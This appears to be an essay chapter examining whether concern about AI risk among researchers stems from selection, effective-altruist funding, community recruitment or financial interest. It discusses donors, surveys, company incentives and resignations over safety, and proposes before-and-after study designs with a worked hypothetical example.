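Some recruitment targets people who influence others. In Hendrix's (2024) interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society calls it a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. He says non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says philanthropists also pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some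 arrive already sharing the AI safety outlook. Such fellows could spread concern to people who would never take a course. To find out whether they do, someone would have to compare their articles or advice with those of similar people who had no fellowship.

People also join the effective altruism community for companionship. Ahmed has met people wearing its merchandise who told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Some of them may adopt the ideas after a few years among friends who hold them, while others may just enjoy the social events.

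### Who pays for AI safety

For years AI safety depended heavily on one donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the student magazine 34th Street (2026), he committed billions of dollars to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Much of that money went to other causes, such as global health. EA Crux Project estimates that philanthropists spent $110–130 million on AI safety in 2024.

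Funding sources have since become more varied. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Investors want a return and governments have their own priorities, so a researcher no longer has to please effective altruists to get paid. However, many government programmes hire people who came through the older network.

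The collapse of one donor offers a rough test of how much AI safety depends on money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that November. Ahmed and her colleagues had asked themselves what would make their research worthwhile if the whole community dissolved within a year, but the community grew. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers at leading AI conferences, counts 160 on AI safety in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

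This growth suggests that the community did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money, but other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy. The number of papers is a poor measure of belief. A researcher may describe her work as safety research because the subject has become fashionable or grants are available. Ahmed mentions funding pools of about $20 million that philanthropists helped set up through the US National Science Foundation.

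Grants do not match research interest very well either. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants. This is surely partly because AI companies employ their own interpretability researchers, whose salaries do not appear in grant records. Still, the small amount of grant money for one of the field's most popular subjects is a problem for the claim that philanthropists bought its research agenda.

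Ahmed also points out that the people who are certain of disaster and want to stop AI development are not particularly well funded. If donors' money were the main cause of concern about AI, we might expect the most alarmed people to be the best funded.

### The AI safety community as Ahmed and her colleagues describe it

Ahmed and four colleagues started with the list of projects that the FTX Future Fund supported and asked how the people behind them built and maintained a community. They examined forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research support each other. For example, a newcomer attracted by a forum post might get a grant, write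 another post and judge the next prize competition.

In interviews about the study, Ahmed says that, as a result, members share a small set of books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. She says they often publish on forums without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly, because they consider the problem urgent. The community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations. Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment, and presented early results in a 2025 talk on what she calls the field's "epistemic monoculture" (Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025)).

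Her account explains well how a belief could spread and survive, but a description of a community cannot show how many members came to the belief there and how many already held it when they joined. Some of her observations suggest that recruitment does not fully explain the belief. She recalls that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT appeared, which sounds more like a reaction to the technology than a result of recruitment. She also found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

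In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier uses the study to argue almost the opposite. He notes that the community includes people from many countries and professions, among them AI developers who could lose money under strict regulation. He thinks this variety makes it hard to dismiss the community as insular. His argument works better against the claim that everyone in it has the same financial interest than against the claim that they share the same sources, since a lawyer in Minnesota and a biologist in London may both have got their views from Bostrom.

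The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors explained that critical papers on this subject had been hard to publish elsewhere. Reviewers who share the authors' outlook may miss a paper's weaknesses, and Ahmed makes the same complaint about AI safety forums.

### Do donors influence the research?

Effective altruist donors have paid for some of the best-known evidence on concern about AI. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers told Scientific American that the funding may have influenced how its survey asks about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, said more and more people were reconsidering whether to let the movement set the agenda for the AI industry and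 its regulation.

In reply, Katja Grace told Scientific American that researchers' views on existential risk are important enough for at least one survey to ask about them, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She has written a long article on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and says her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that such surveys have been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money goes to respondents, to encourage people of all opinions to reply. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias for the donors' benefit.

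These are good replies to the accusation that she adjusted the results, but they don't address a subtler influence that requires no dishonesty. Donors who worry about extinction pay for surveys about extinction, and if donors who worry about discrimination have less money, there will be fewer surveys about discrimination. Newspapers then have a new extinction figure to report every year or two. Even if each survey is accurate, together they can give a misleading impression of what researchers care about most.

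Donors have also funded research that produced awkward findings for them. Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week debate in which the sceptics hardly changed their views, and a fellowship funded Field's survey, which found that a short text had no detectable effect on researchers.

Pressure to agree may be stronger inside the effective altruism movement than in commissioned research. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay by a critic who knew the movement well, claims that personal connections and a growing attachment to a party line had begun to determine which ideas succeeded, while the movement's donors were funding academic institutes that worked on the same ideas. People who pointed this out were praised, but others did very little about it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to name all their funders, report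 results that went against them, and commission at least one hostile team to try to replicate any major safety claim. Disclosure alone would not have satisfied Weiss-Blatt, since AI Impacts' funding was already public.

Donors could also influence people who know almost nothing about them. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. The professors regarded it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the donor's ideology. Such a professor might become interested in AI risk during that term, but a wish to please a donor she knew nothing about is unlikely to be the reason.

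Money from AI safety cannot explain much of the concern among AI researchers in general. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least 41% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of 10% or more. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if all of them gave high estimates, they would be only about a quarter of the respondents who gave such estimates. Most of the others earn their living from AI progress, which should make them less inclined to call it dangerous.

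### The interests of people who build AI

The clearest sign that such interests matter comes from the University College London survey, in which O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. None of the company researchers named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those in universities. But they were slightly more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%), which is an inconvenient worry for an AI company's employee. People who already think public fears are exaggerated may also be more willing to join a company.

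Pay can push beliefs about AI risk in different directions even within one company. Ahmed imagines someone earning $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. That salary depends on AI being dangerous enough to need alignment researchers, but not so dangerous that the company should close. If income shaped her opinion, she would probably come to think that the risk is serious and that her employer is handling it better than anyone else would. A colleague who sells the product would have less financial reason to believe in the risk.

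An engineer's shares may matter more than her salary, because they tie her wealth to the company's future and she often loses some of them if she leaves early. She may also have spent ten years getting good at work that she and her friends consider valuable. Bengio thinks his need to see his own work as good helped him ignore the arguments about AI risk for years.

People can believe that their work is dangerous and do it anyway. The writer Jasmine Sun interviews people who build AI in San Francisco and goes to their parties. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, some of these researchers think their technology might kill everyone. Sun describes how the fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass", people whom AI leaves with no way of becoming rich, draws talented workers to a few companies (80,000 Hours). An engineer with this fear has a strong reason to take the job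 even if she still believes in the danger, and she can tell herself that somebody will build the technology whatever she does.

Concern also leads people to join or found AI companies. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, argues in the same discussion with Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres notes that, before founding DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were already interested in superintelligence and expected it to be the most important event in history. An employee who worries about AI at one of these companies may therefore have been worried before joining.

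### Resignations over safety

Some employees have left AI companies over safety concerns, a few at large financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His willingness to lose them is strong evidence that he was sincere. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

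Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had become less important there than new products. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month and continued similar work, so he probably gave up less than Kokotajlo expected to, and his complaint was about one company. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, left later that year and said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone.

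These cases show that some insiders are worried enough to leave, but not how many. Engineers who quit for a higher salary don't make headlines, nor do worried ones who leave quietly for a university. To work out what share leave over safety concerns, we would need to know how many people left each company, why they left, and how many equally worried colleagues stayed. Kokotajlo, Leike and Adler also worked on safety or policy, so they were probably concerned before they joined.

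Departures can change a company's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees are worried about extinction, and each year 20% of the worried employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. If the company hires nobody, the worried share will fall from 30% to 19% in five years. Hiring from AI safety programmes would raise the share, and could make it look as if the work had made people worried.

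### Telling selection from influence

To separate the two, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after they join a course or company, and compare them with similar people who did not join. A fellowship with more applicants than places would suit this, because those who narrowly missed a place should be much like those who narrowly got one. For example, both groups could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe twice, a year apart.

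| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the programme | 20% | 26% |
| Narrowly rejected | 20% | 24% |
| Never applied | 5% | 6% |

At the end of the year, participants' estimates are 20 percentage points higher than those of people who never applied, but 15 of those points were there at the start. Participants' estimates rose by six points over the year. Rejected applicants' rose by four, perhaps because they kept reading about AI or saw worrying news, so the programme itself added only two points. A survey taken only at the end would have shown the same 20-point gap if the programme had caused all of it.

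The audience survey at Harvard measured people before and after they heard the case for concern, but it covered a single hour and had no comparison group. Economists have studied a similar question more thoroughly in their own students, who tend to be less generous than others. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) tracked donations by University of Washington students over several years. Economics majors gave less than other students, but taking economics courses did not change how much they gave, so the gap came from selection. Students in other subjects did give less after taking economics courses. If AI safety courses work similarly, they may have little effect on the committed people who go on to careers in the field and more effect on those who take one course out of curiosity.

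The same method would work for AI companies if researchers surveyed new employees in their first week and kept surveying those who left. Researchers could also compare employees' views before and after their shares rose sharply in value. If financial interest affects belief, employees with the most shares should become less worried about risks that might force the company to stop, while colleagues who do the same work but own few shares should not.
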